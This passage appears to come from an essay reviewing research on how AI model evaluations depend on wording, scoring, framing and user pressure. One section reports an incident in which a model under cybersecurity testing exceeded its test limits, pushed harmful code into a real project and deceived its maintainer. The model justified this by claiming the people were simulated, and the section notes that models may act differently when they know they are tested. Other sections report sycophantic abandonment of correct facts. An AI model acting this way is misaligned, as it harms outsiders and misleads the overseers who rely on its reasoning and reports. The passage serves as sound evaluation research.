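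But the synonyms may have changed more than the wording. In the published example, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and another option changes from "Homeostatic regulation" to "Equilibrium regulation". "Hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, so a psychology student who knew it well might hesitate over the replacement. The model that wrote the synonyms was told to keep technical terms, but the researchers describe no human check of whether it did. So the 7.7 points probably reflect some loss of information as well as sensitivity to wording.

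*Brittlebench*, a test suite from Meta that covers six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, found a much smaller effect. Llama-3.3-70B lost 0.8 points on average when GPT-4o changed the vocabulary, while the same model lost 9.3 points on MMLU in the study by Kostić and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that they replaced words in the answer options as well as in the question.

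*Brittlebench* tried three kinds of paraphrase and reported the worst result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points, the six open models lost at most 1.2 each, and GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. GPT-5's drop is hard to attribute to paraphrasing in particular, because the model lost at least 3.5 points under every change made within the text or to its content. Even extra spaces around punctuation lowered its score by 3.7 points, compared with about one point at most for the other models.

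Typing errors and stray characters lowered accuracy more than paraphrases did. Typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 4.3 points and GPT-5's by 9.3, though the typo rate was high, with each word having a 50% chance of being altered. Putting five quotation marks before the question and five after it caused the largest average loss, and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. Combining two changes usually lowered accuracy further, and some pairs reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by about 45%.

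When a programming prompt contained split words, models copied the splits into their code, writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number". The logic was often sound, but the program would not run. Changes of this type lowered Qwen3-32B's score on a programming benchmark from 37% to 1%. A person reading the output would see a trivial error, so the score greatly understates how well the model understood the task.

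Rewording can also change which model looks best. In *Brittlebench*, a single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure overstates the disruption, because even one swap between two closely matched models counts as a new order. Kostić and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical. On MMLU, τ was 0.98 after synonyms replaced some of the words, which means that only two or three of the 253 possible pairs of models changed places. Nearly every model's score had fallen by a similar amount. On SQuAD, rearranging sentences lowered τ to 0.87, or about 16 pairs. Rankings are therefore fairly safe for telling strong models from weak ones, but not for choosing between models with similar ranks.

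### How much comes from the marking

*State of What Art?* (2024) tested several OpenAI models on the same homophone task, using four paraphrases of the instructions. The models' scores and ranking varied widely from one paraphrase to another. Results like this led many researchers to treat sensitivity to wording as a basic weakness of language models, but Hua and colleagues suspected that the variation came from how answers were marked.

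One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates varied the instructions and the layout of the answers but left the text of the question alone. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the usual method ranks the permitted answers by the probability the model gives them. Under that method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, marked them against the key, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent, and the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

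This is strong evidence that rigid scoring can create huge spreads. But the comparison changes the answer format as well as the scoring, because the model also gets to write an answer in its own way. A result on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, helps to separate the two effects. Conventional software marked written answers using rules that recognise equivalent expressions, and its scores were about as steady as the AI judge's. The steadiness therefore seems to come from careful marking, whether or not an AI does it.

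Several results in the other studies fit this explanation. Kostić and colleagues scored SQuAD answers in three ways. Synonyms lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 4.5 points when the answer had to match exactly, by 3.7 when partial overlap counted, and by 1.9 on a measure of similar meaning. The scales are not strictly comparable, but the loss shrinks as the marking becomes more lenient.

*Brittlebench* accepts a multiple-choice answer only if the model puts the letter between two prescribed markers. When the prompt included worked examples and the researchers added quotation marks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, about half the score expected from blind guessing. Confusion about the questions alone would not produce a score that low, so the software probably couldn't read many of the answers. *Brittlebench* also reports a score of only 65% for Qwen3-32B on unaltered GSM8K problems, compared with 94%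 in tests by Faghih and colleagues, so part of the 45-point loss it reports after adding characters may have little to do with arithmetic.

The results of Faghih and colleagues are harder to explain away. They used four AI judges to label the factual answers and accepted a label only when at least three agreed, including both OpenAI judges. For mathematics, their software treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same. Even with these checks, individual answers changed with the wording.

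A human check by Hua and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Annotators marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model per benchmark and all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right with every template or wrong with every template, which the researchers take as a sign that the template hardly matters. But on the other 27%, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, that figure was 48%. The half-point standard deviation in the total does not show these changes.

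Both studies tested GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA. Hua and colleagues found that its correctness was the same under every template for 88% of questions. In the data from Faghih and colleagues, it was right under at least one wording for 22.5% of questions and under every wording for 8.4%, so its correctness varied for 14.1% and stayed the same for about 86%. The two papers thus observed much the same behaviour but reached nearly opposite conclusions, largely because they disagree about whether to look at the total score or at individual questions. Someone comparing models can mostly rely on the total, provided the marking is good, but a patient or a student needs the figure for individual questions.

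The remedy that Hua and colleagues recommend also depends on AI judges. Their judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed closely with human annotators, and a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave almost the same results for most models. Gemini's own answers were an exception. The standard deviation of their accuracy across templates was 2.0 points when Gemini marked them and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini did, a fourfold difference in apparent sensitivity. Comparing a short answer with a key is also about the easiest kind of judging, so success at it is weak evidence that an AI judge would mark essays consistently.

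### Rewording and choices

Most of this research concerns answers that are right or wrong. Much less of it examines whether rewording changes what a model chooses to do. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a little evidence in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, where they used paraphrases as a control while studying something else.

The researchers wanted to know why models often first help a person or animal in no real danger while an object is being ruined. In one scenario, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in. The model chooses which to take out first, and the other stays in the water for another minute. In one experiment, the model described the risk to each side, and the researchers edited that description before the model chose. One version removed the comparison of risks, and another paraphrased it.

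Qwen3.5-27B chose the side facing greater harm 39.8% of the time with the original descriptions and 38.8% with the paraphrased ones, a negligible change. For a second model, dots3-note-prev, the figure fell from 97.1% to 91.4%, compared with 81.5% when the comparison was missing altogether. Li and colleagues give no margin of error for the effect of paraphrasing alone, so the six-point fall could be real or due to chance.

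The researchers also edited reasoning in which a model had said, for example, that living beings come before property. Removing such a statement made three Qwen models 10 to 15 points less likely to choose the person or animal, but paraphrasing it had no such effect. Both experiments suggest that the content of a statement matters more than its wording. They provide little evidence about how users' wording affects choices, because the researchers reworded text that the model had produced and left the scenario and the final question unchanged. The first experiment also used only eight scenarios, so the researchers could easily have missed a wording effect that pushed some choices one way and some the other.

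### Whether stronger models are steadier

Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen3 model, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Averaged over the four benchmarks, larger models were more accurate and changed label less often. Reasoning at length before answering also helped in some cases, but not all. For the largest model, it reduced changed labels on TruthfulQA from 13.7% to 9.5% but increased them on SimpleQA from 15.0% to 20.5%. Reasoning can correct a misreading of the question, but it may do little when the model has only partly learned a fact.

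*Brittlebench* found that reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but not much less sensitive to small changes in the text of a question. When questions had typos, missing small words and extra spaces, the model lost 2.4 points with reasoning and 2.8 without.

Kostić and colleagues argue that larger models are not reliably more robust. When synonyms replaced the original words, larger models' scores fell less on SQuAD and AMEGA but more on MMLU, where the correlation between size and loss was 0.84. The MMLU result arises partly because a very small model that scores near the 25% expected from guessing has almost no points to lose. As a share of the points scored above guessing, Qwen3-235B lost less than Qwen3-4B, about 16% (9.4 of 60.5 points) compared with about 24% (9.7 of 41).

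The difficulty of the questions matters at least as much as the size of the model. GPT-4.1 changed label on 3% of GSM8K questions, where it scored 94%, and on 14% of SimpleQA questions, where it scored 38%. Faghih and colleagues also found the reliability gap widest for models of middling accuracy. We would expect both results if wording mainly changes the outcome on questions that a model can only just answer. A more capable model has fewer of those on any given test, so it looks steadier, but it may well be unsteady again on harder questions.

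The newest models these studies tested on reworded questions are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than half a point, which suggests that an ordinary paraphrase will barely change a current leading model's score on a familiar exam. The score doesn't show how many individual answers change, and *Brittlebench* doesn't report that number for paraphrases alone. The number matters because people tend to seek a second opinion on difficult diagnoses or borderline essays, where wording is most likely to change the answer.

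## The same skill called on in different ways

Paraphrasing a problem doesn't change its correct answer. A tester can also change the numbers in a problem, the rule behind it or the kind of response it calls for, which may change the answer but not the skill needed to reach it. When teachers examine people, they rely on skills carrying over between such versions. A pupil who can find 15% of 80 can almost certainly find 15% of 60, and a student who explains a rhyme scheme well can probably spot a line that breaks it. With AI models, such inferences sometimes hold and sometimes fail badly.

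### Familiar problems with new details

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in the blanks 50 times to make 50 versions of the same test. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the original problems. Google's Gemma-2-9B averaged 79%, down from 87%, while GPT-4o scored almost the same (94.9%, down from 95.0%).

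The researchers also highlighted the spread in scores between versions, which was more than 12 points for Gemma-2-9B. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system that averages 80% would typically show a gap of about 18 points between its best and worst scores on 50 such tests by chance alone. The fall in average scores is stronger evidence because it occurred in most of the models. Memorization of the original problems would explain the fall, although some of the new numbers may also have made the arithmetic harder.

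A second experiment added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such remarks lowered accuracy by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model, about 32 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

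The problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has, so the five small ones count. The wrong answer is a little defensible, because people seldom mention the size of five kiwis for no reason, and a reader might suppose that the small ones should be left out. At least for the models of 2024, a good score on tidy exam problems was a poor guide to performance on problems that contained an irrelevant fact, as most real ones do.

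In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) made 11 kinds of task unfamiliar by changing the rules instead of the details. For example, models had to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, or predict what a program would do if the programming language counted list positions from one instead of zero.

The clearest case is addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. To add 27 and 62, we first add 7 and 2, which makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so the answer is 100. In base 10, the answer would be 89. The method is the same in both, except that we carry at nine in base 9 and at ten in base 10.

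GPT-4, then the strongest model available, was almost always right in base 10 and much less accurate in base 9. The researchers also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes next, to check that the models had understood the new rule. The models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, so they weren't just reciting. They seem to have had some general method, plus a good deal of practice at the usual version.

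Most people who add flawlessly in base 10 would also slip in base 9 if they had to be quick, but that wouldn't mean they can't add. So a failure on the altered task doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill, though the original score does overstate how well it will perform when the rules are unusual, as when a tax office applies a new allowance or a school adopts a marking scheme that contradicts common practice.

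### Easy questions, sixteen times over

Models have improved a lot since those two studies. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, November 2026) tests for what remains of the problem by giving 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. A small category of questions has models manipulate symbols strictly by rule and ignore their meaning, which is similar to adding in base 9.

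The questions come in 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the same logic. Some variations are therefore not equivalent framings of the seed question, since a picture with different mugs, for example, can have a different answer.

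The main measure is family pass^4, which extends pass^k from a single question to a whole family. As Faisal explains it, a model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, which makes 16 correct answers. The researchers ran each question six times. The best model's score of 92.4% would be 125.7 families out of 136, so the scores must allow partial credit. The usual pass^k formula would produce it if the researchers applied the formula to each question and multiplied the results:

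credit for a family = [C(c₁, 4) × C(c₂, 4) × C(c₃, 4) × C(c₄, 4)] / C(6, 4)⁴

where c₁ to c₄ are the numbers of correct answers out of six for the four questions. Under this formula, one mistake in a family's 24 answers would cut its credit to a third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four attempts from six would avoid the mistake.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their family pass^4 scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on whole families. He lists family scores of 80.5% for Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 18.6% for the weakest of the 18 models.

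Kelly and colleagues compare these figures with family pass@4, the matching measure of what a model can do at its best. All five leading models scored 100% on it, and across the 18 models the difference between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. The researchers call this difference the Family Reliability Gap. Part of it may reflect a lack of ability, depending on what family pass@4 requires. Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once. If one correct answer in 16 is enough, a model could score 100% without ever solving some of the variations.

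GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes fell mostly within a few families. It completed 92.4% of families, but would have completed only about 70% (0.978¹⁶) if each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right. This is fairly good news for users, who can learn to avoid a type of question that often goes wrong. It also complicates a warning from Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, that a model with 96–98% accuracy could fail most tasks that have many steps. At 97% accuracy per step, a model would fail just over half of 23-step tasks if its errors were independent. If its errors were clustered, it would complete some long tasks without trouble and fail others nearly every time.

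The way the researchers chose their questions affects all of these numbers. A seed question could enter the exam only if reviewers found a failure on it shocking and at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The screening took place in May and June 2026 and used Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The 85.8% score therefore comes from an exam that leaves out the easy questions every model gets right every time, and the exam's failure rates are surely higher than the rates for everyday questions in general.

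Luck has the opposite effect. With five models and four tries each, a question had 20 chances to produce an error. Even if every model had a 98% chance of answering it correctly each time, there was a 33% chance of at least one error, which would put the question in the exam. The exam therefore contains some questions that aren't weak spots, and these will look easier when someone runs them again.

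The filter may also have biased the ranking. Four of the five screening models came from Google or Anthropic, so questions that those companies' models get wrong had more chances to be included than questions that OpenAI's models get wrong. If newer models share some of the weaknesses of older ones from the same company, OpenAI's models had a small advantage. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead may still be real, but the exam is better evidence that leading models are uneven than of which company's model is steadiest.

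The scores also don't show that models are less dependable than people. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed in the final set correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The leading models scored higher on a single try, even though the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest. Someone with a constant 90.8% chance of answering correctly would get 16 right in a row only about 21% of the time. Human mistakes are probably clustered too, so the true figure would be higher, but it might well be below 85.8%.

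People and models differ in where they go wrong. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Rojas found that 31% of wrong answers misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% miscounted objects. The exam has 316 questions with images and 228 with text alone, so a question with an image produced, on average, at least about twice as many wrong answers as one without. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning before answering helped far less with images than with text and symbols. If a model misreads an image, it can reason carefully and at length from that misreading and still get the answer wrong.

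We can safely assume that a person who does graduate mathematics can count mugs, because people learn to count first. We can't assume the same of a model that learned the two skills separately. A model's success on a written medical or legal exam is therefore weak evidence of how well it will read a chart, a scanned form or a page of handwriting, even when the reasoning that follows is identical.

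### Explaining a concept and using it

Examiners often ask students to define a term, because someone who can define it can usually apply it. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of language models in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

The researchers start from a theory that exams work on people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. A small set of questions can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings, so that anyone who answers them all correctly will also tell correct uses of the concept from incorrect ones in every other case. The researchers call these questions a keystone set. A model might misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would, and then it could answer every question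 in the set correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. They call such a case a potemkin.

In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then had to fill in the missing end of a line in an ABAB poem and chose a word that didn't rhyme. When they asked whether the word rhymed, GPT-4o correctly said it didn't.

The main experiment covered 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, first defined each concept. They then had to decide whether examples fitted it, write new examples, and edit existing ones so that they did or did not fit. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had done so, the reported failure rate was 55% for classifying examples and 40% each for writing and editing them.

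The 55% is double the models' actual error rate. Someone who guesses whether an example fits will be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would give a rate of 100%. The models misclassified about 27% of the examples, which is still a lot for concepts that they could define.

There are good reasons to doubt that the kind of misunderstanding the study found is unique to AI. The argument holds only if people who can define a concept also understand it, and many teachers would dispute that. A first-year psychology student can recite the definition of the sunk cost fallacy and then fail to notice it in a friend's story about a bad relationship. A fair comparison would give people the same sequence of tasks and look at the failures of those who got the definition right.

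Another problem is that nearly all the definitions were correct, so restricting the analysis to cases with a correct definition hardly changes the results. The failure rates are close to the ordinary error rates on the three harder tasks. Definitions are also among the easiest things to ask a language model for, since its training text contains thousands of them, while a new example can't be copied from that text. The result could simply mean that applying a concept is harder than defining it.

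Some of the literary tasks also test more than understanding of the concept. Rhymes depend on sound and haiku depend on syllables, but a model receives text as tokens, which don't directly represent either. A model could understand what a haiku is and still miscount the syllables, much as the models in Google DeepMind's exam misread pictures. This objection doesn't apply to game theory, where wrong answers are harder to attribute to the way the model receives text.

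I expect current models to do much better on these particular tasks, since all seven models in the experiment date from early 2025 or before.

Whichever explanation is right, the inference disputed in the study, that a model can apply a rule because it can state it, is still unsafe when the model is used as an assessor. If a model can state the legal test for negligence, that shows the test appeared in its training text. Finding out whether it can apply the test requires giving it cases, including some that don't involve negligence.

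### Producing an answer and recognising a good one

GPT-4o's rejection of its own rhyme points to a separate gap between producing an answer and judging one. People usually find judging easier. Most of us can tell that a joke is funny or a chair wobbles without being able to write a joke or build a chair.

Language models can fail in the opposite direction. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, by Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, gives an example from 2023. ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false. Across the paper's tasks, GPT-4's judgement of an answer agreed with the answer it had produced only 76% of the time.

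A figure like 76% can occur even if the two abilities aren't very different. If a model were 90% accurate at both, with independent errors, the two would agree only 82% of the time, just as two runs of the imaginary 90% system do. Slightly lower accuracy would give 76%. The arithmetic example is stranger, because the model clearly could do the sum.

Mancoridis and colleagues ran a similar test. They asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result fitted the concept. Scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.64, where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is what random answers would produce. Such a wide range suggests that the inconsistency depends on the model and the task, and isn't inherent to language models.

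*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by West, Lu and colleagues, found that models often matched or beat people at producing text and images, but did worse than people at choosing the best of several candidates or answering questions about what they had produced. One plausible reason is that their training rewarded them mainly for producing expert-looking work. Human experts generally have to understand such work before they can produce it.

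The gap matters when a company has a model check its own answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right, but judges answers correctly only 90% of the time. When it reviews its work, it will catch 45 of its 50 mistakes but also reject 95 correct answers, so only about a third of the 140 answers it rejects will be wrong. If it replaced every rejected answer with a worse one, its score would fall. These figures are optimistic because they rest on the assumption that a model is no more likely to miss its own mistakes than anyone else's.

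A model may write excellent essays but be mediocre at marking them, or the reverse. Anyone who wants to use a model as a marker therefore has to test its marking, using essays of known quality that include some that are fluent but bad.

### Saying and acting

The last gap is between what a model says about an action and what it does. Asking a model whether an action would be wrong calls on the same judgement as giving it a task in which it could take that action, but its answer may not match its conduct.

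The best evidence comes from an accident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, models being tested for cybersecurity skills took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test (AISI, 2026). In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and deceived its maintainer. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

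Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards for generally available models were off. The model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs. That is a high rate, but it comes from one kind of task under unusually permissive conditions, so we can infer little from it about how often this happens in ordinary use.

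In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation to understand the behaviour. They watched what models did and how they reasoned during the task, and also asked them directly what the task allowed. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

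A direct question draws attention to the possible harm, which may never come up in a long technical task. That can't be the whole explanation, because during the task Mythos 5 often did consider whether the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues report that it frequently concluded, with invalid justifications, that the people were part of the simulation.

This has at least two possible explanations. The model's judgement may have changed with the setting, so that in the middle of a task it came to believe something it would have rejected in a calm conversation. Or the task may have driven its actions, and the reasoning was an excuse for them. The experiments don't show which is right, and the effect on the person the model acts against is the same either way. The difference matters for oversight, because someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning could be reassured by an explanation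 that isn't true.

The replications were simulations, so a model that treated the people in them as simulated was, in a sense, right. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that testers should still count the behaviour as important evidence of a failure. That seems correct, since the model reasoned in much the same way about real people in the original incident. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

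Companies and regulators often find it convenient to ask a model about its principles, because the answers are quick to collect and easy to read. In this case, the answers were often sound but the conduct did not match them. An exam board that wants to know whether a model would mark down a student for using dialect could ask it, and would probably get a thoughtful reply about fairness. The board would learn more by giving the model two sets of essays that differ only in dialect and comparing the marks.

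## Leading wording, pressure from the asker and signs of a test

Unlike the paraphrases in the earlier experiments, real questions often favour a particular answer. A patient can ask how likely an operation is to succeed or how likely it is to fail, a user can say which answer they expect, and a task can look like part of an exam. None of this changes the facts of the case, but it can push a model's answers in a consistent direction, so the errors don't cancel out over many users.

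### Gains and losses

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose to save the 200. Another group read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this second group, 78% chose the gamble.

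If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the two descriptions match, although a reader could take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would weaken the equivalence a little. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people tend to avoid a gamble when the outcomes look like gains and accept one when they look like losses.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, looked for a related effect in AI advice. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, in which someone is considering an action that might not work. Each scenario gave either the chance of success or the matching chance of failure, such as "80% chance of success" or "20% chance of not succeeding". Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain", and rate its risk from 1 to 5.

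The model's recommendation differed between the two framings in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. It went from "yes" to "no" in only 42 (0.63%). In 1,301, the model answered "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success and "no" when it gave the chance of failure, and in another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". These two shifts make up 92% of the changes, and in both the model was more negative when the prompt mentioned failure, whereas random variation would have produced changes in both directions.

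A smaller test with three models and 32 scenarios confirmed that this wasn't ordinary randomness. A model's recommendation changed 7.1% of the time when it got the same conversational wording again, compared with 34.3% when the framing changed as well.

Mentioning failure also raised the risk ratings, by 0.285 points on average across all seven models. In the smaller test, the rise was 0.363 points with either the original template or conversational wording. A rise that size would result if about 36% of the ratings went up by one point and the rest stayed the same. The ratings measure how risky a model says an action is, not how often it would choose a gamble. Human raters who didn't know which framing a reply came from also thought the replies to the failure version presented more risk (3.51 against 3.24).

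Models became more cautious when they read about losses, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's students became bolder. The two results are compatible because the choices were different. In the disease problem, both options involve deaths, and only the gamble offers a chance that nobody dies. In the scenarios from Zhang and colleagues, the gamble is the action itself, and mentioning its failure rate makes it less attractive. The closer human parallel is that people rate minced beef more highly when it is labelled 75% lean than when it is labelled 25% fat.

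Most of the scenarios have no correct answer, so we can't say which of the two recommendations was wrong. Responding to the wording may also be reasonable, because somebody who writes about the chance of failure may be worried about it, and a good adviser would notice. That might justify a gentler reply or a question about how much the person could bear to lose, but not a higher risk rating, since the risk is the same.

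Ratings shifted most when the odds were poor, by 0.535 points for actions with a 20% chance of success compared with 0.109 points for those with an 80% chance. The effect also varied by model, with GPT-4o-mini changing its recommendation in 63% of comparisons, GPT-5 in 33% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 23%. Even the two lower rates are high for models that people consult about surgery and savings, although most of these changes made the answer firmer or vaguer and very few reversed it.

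### Questions with "not" in them

If a model agrees that someone should do something, it should disagree that they should not do it. With a double negative, as in "they should not refuse to do it", it should agree again. To compare these answers, a researcher has to convert each one into whether the model supports the action.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, did this for 23 models and 14 moral dilemmas, such as whether to steal to pay for medical care. They worded each dilemma in four ways, asked each version 30 times, and recorded whether the model agreed or disagreed. The second column of the table shows which reply counted as endorsing the action. The other columns show how often three groups of models endorsed it.

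| Statement | Reply that endorses the action | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models | Small open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | Agree | 25% | 31% | 29% |
| They should not do it | Disagree | 40% | 27% | 80% |
| They should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | Agree | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| They should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | Disagree | 61% | 49% | 97% |

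For each model and dilemma, the Syntactic Variation Index is the highest of the four endorsement rates minus the lowest. It is 0 if the model takes the same position every time, and 1 if one version always gets an endorsement and another never does. The average was 0.52. With 30 tries per version, an evenly split model that ignored the wording would still score about 0.19, because the four rates would differ by chance.

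The small open models averaged 0.81, and both commercial groups averaged 0.36. The commercial models ranged from 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5, with GPT-5.1 at 0.20.

Elkins and Chun suggest that the weaker models react to a phrase like "rob the store" and miss the "not" in front of it. A simpler explanation is that these models tend to answer "disagree" whatever the statement. The small open models rejected "they should" 71% of the time and "they should not" 80% of the time. A program that always replied "disagree" would score exactly 1.00 on the index, the same score as Olmo 3 7B, the least consistent model in the study. A strength of the design is that it gives the worst possible score to a model that always gives the same answer, which an ordinary paraphrase test would rate as perfectly consistent.

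The scoring may also count some sensible refusals to take sides as fragility. Someone who thinks either choice is fine can reasonably reject both "you should take the job abroad" and "you should not take the job abroad". Elkins and Chun chose dilemmas without an obvious answer and allowed only "agree" or "disagree", so a model with this view would also score 1.00. A third reply, such as "either is acceptable", would help to distinguish these refusals from fragility.

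Explicit reasoning helped one model considerably. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering scored 0.23, against 0.48 for the version that doesn't (lower is better). The improvement was smaller elsewhere, and on some dilemmas reasoning made a model less consistent. This is weak evidence that reasoning helps in general, because the researchers compared only two pairs of models, and the versions in a pair may differ in more than reasoning.

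In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a similar leaning towards "no". One bias they studied was omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm done by failing to act. Their first study compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When a moral rule conflicted with the greater good, models preferred inaction more strongly than people did.

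A model may answer "no" to "Should I report my colleague?" because it favours inaction or because it favours the word "no". Asking "Should I keep quiet?" separates the two biases, because a model that favours inaction will answer "yes" and one that favours the word "no" will answer "no", which now means reporting the colleague. In a second study with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues varied the question in this way and found both biases in the models. Most of the models leaned towards "no" whichever course of action it stood for, while people showed no such leaning. A third study found the same biases with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

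These experiments used models from 2024, and the results from Elkins and Chun suggest that this effect is largely absent from some later ones. Where it remains, it is easy to miss, because the person asking sees only one version of the question and gets a well-argued reply. Negative wording in an AI judge's instructions could cause the same problem.

### When the user disagrees

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Training that rewards replies people like is one suspected cause. A user can apply pressure by suggesting an answer in the first message ("I'm fairly sure it's B"), claiming expertise ("as a nurse, I can tell you that's wrong"), or continuing to object after the model has answered.

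UNESCO and University College London tested all but the first of these in a study of climate information, which they presented in November 2026. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that the study covered up to 33 models, nine datasets, 13 languages and 656 questions about climate policy. Without pressure, the best models answered 88–96% of textbook-style questions correctly.

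The researchers then challenged answers that 15 of the models had got right. According to allAfrica (2026), they first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise, then offered fabricated evidence. Every model changed some of its correct answers. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that models came to confirm false statements, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

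Of the answers that models changed, about 80% changed at the first disagreement. If such concessions caused the whole fall in accuracy, the first objection lowered accuracy by about 25 to 28 points. That is the most worrying number in the study, because the first objection contained no argument or evidence. A model that changes its answer after reading a convincing fake citation has at least been misled about something it may have had no way to check.

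The researchers challenged only correct answers, so every change was for the worse. The study therefore can't show whether the models would have given up wrong answers as readily. Some answers might also have changed if the user had just repeated the question.

The study found that performance also depended on the language of the question. The average score was 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. A translated question has the same correct answer, so these are equivalent framings. But people don't choose between languages as they might between two English wordings, and someone who speaks only Swahili always gets the lower accuracy.

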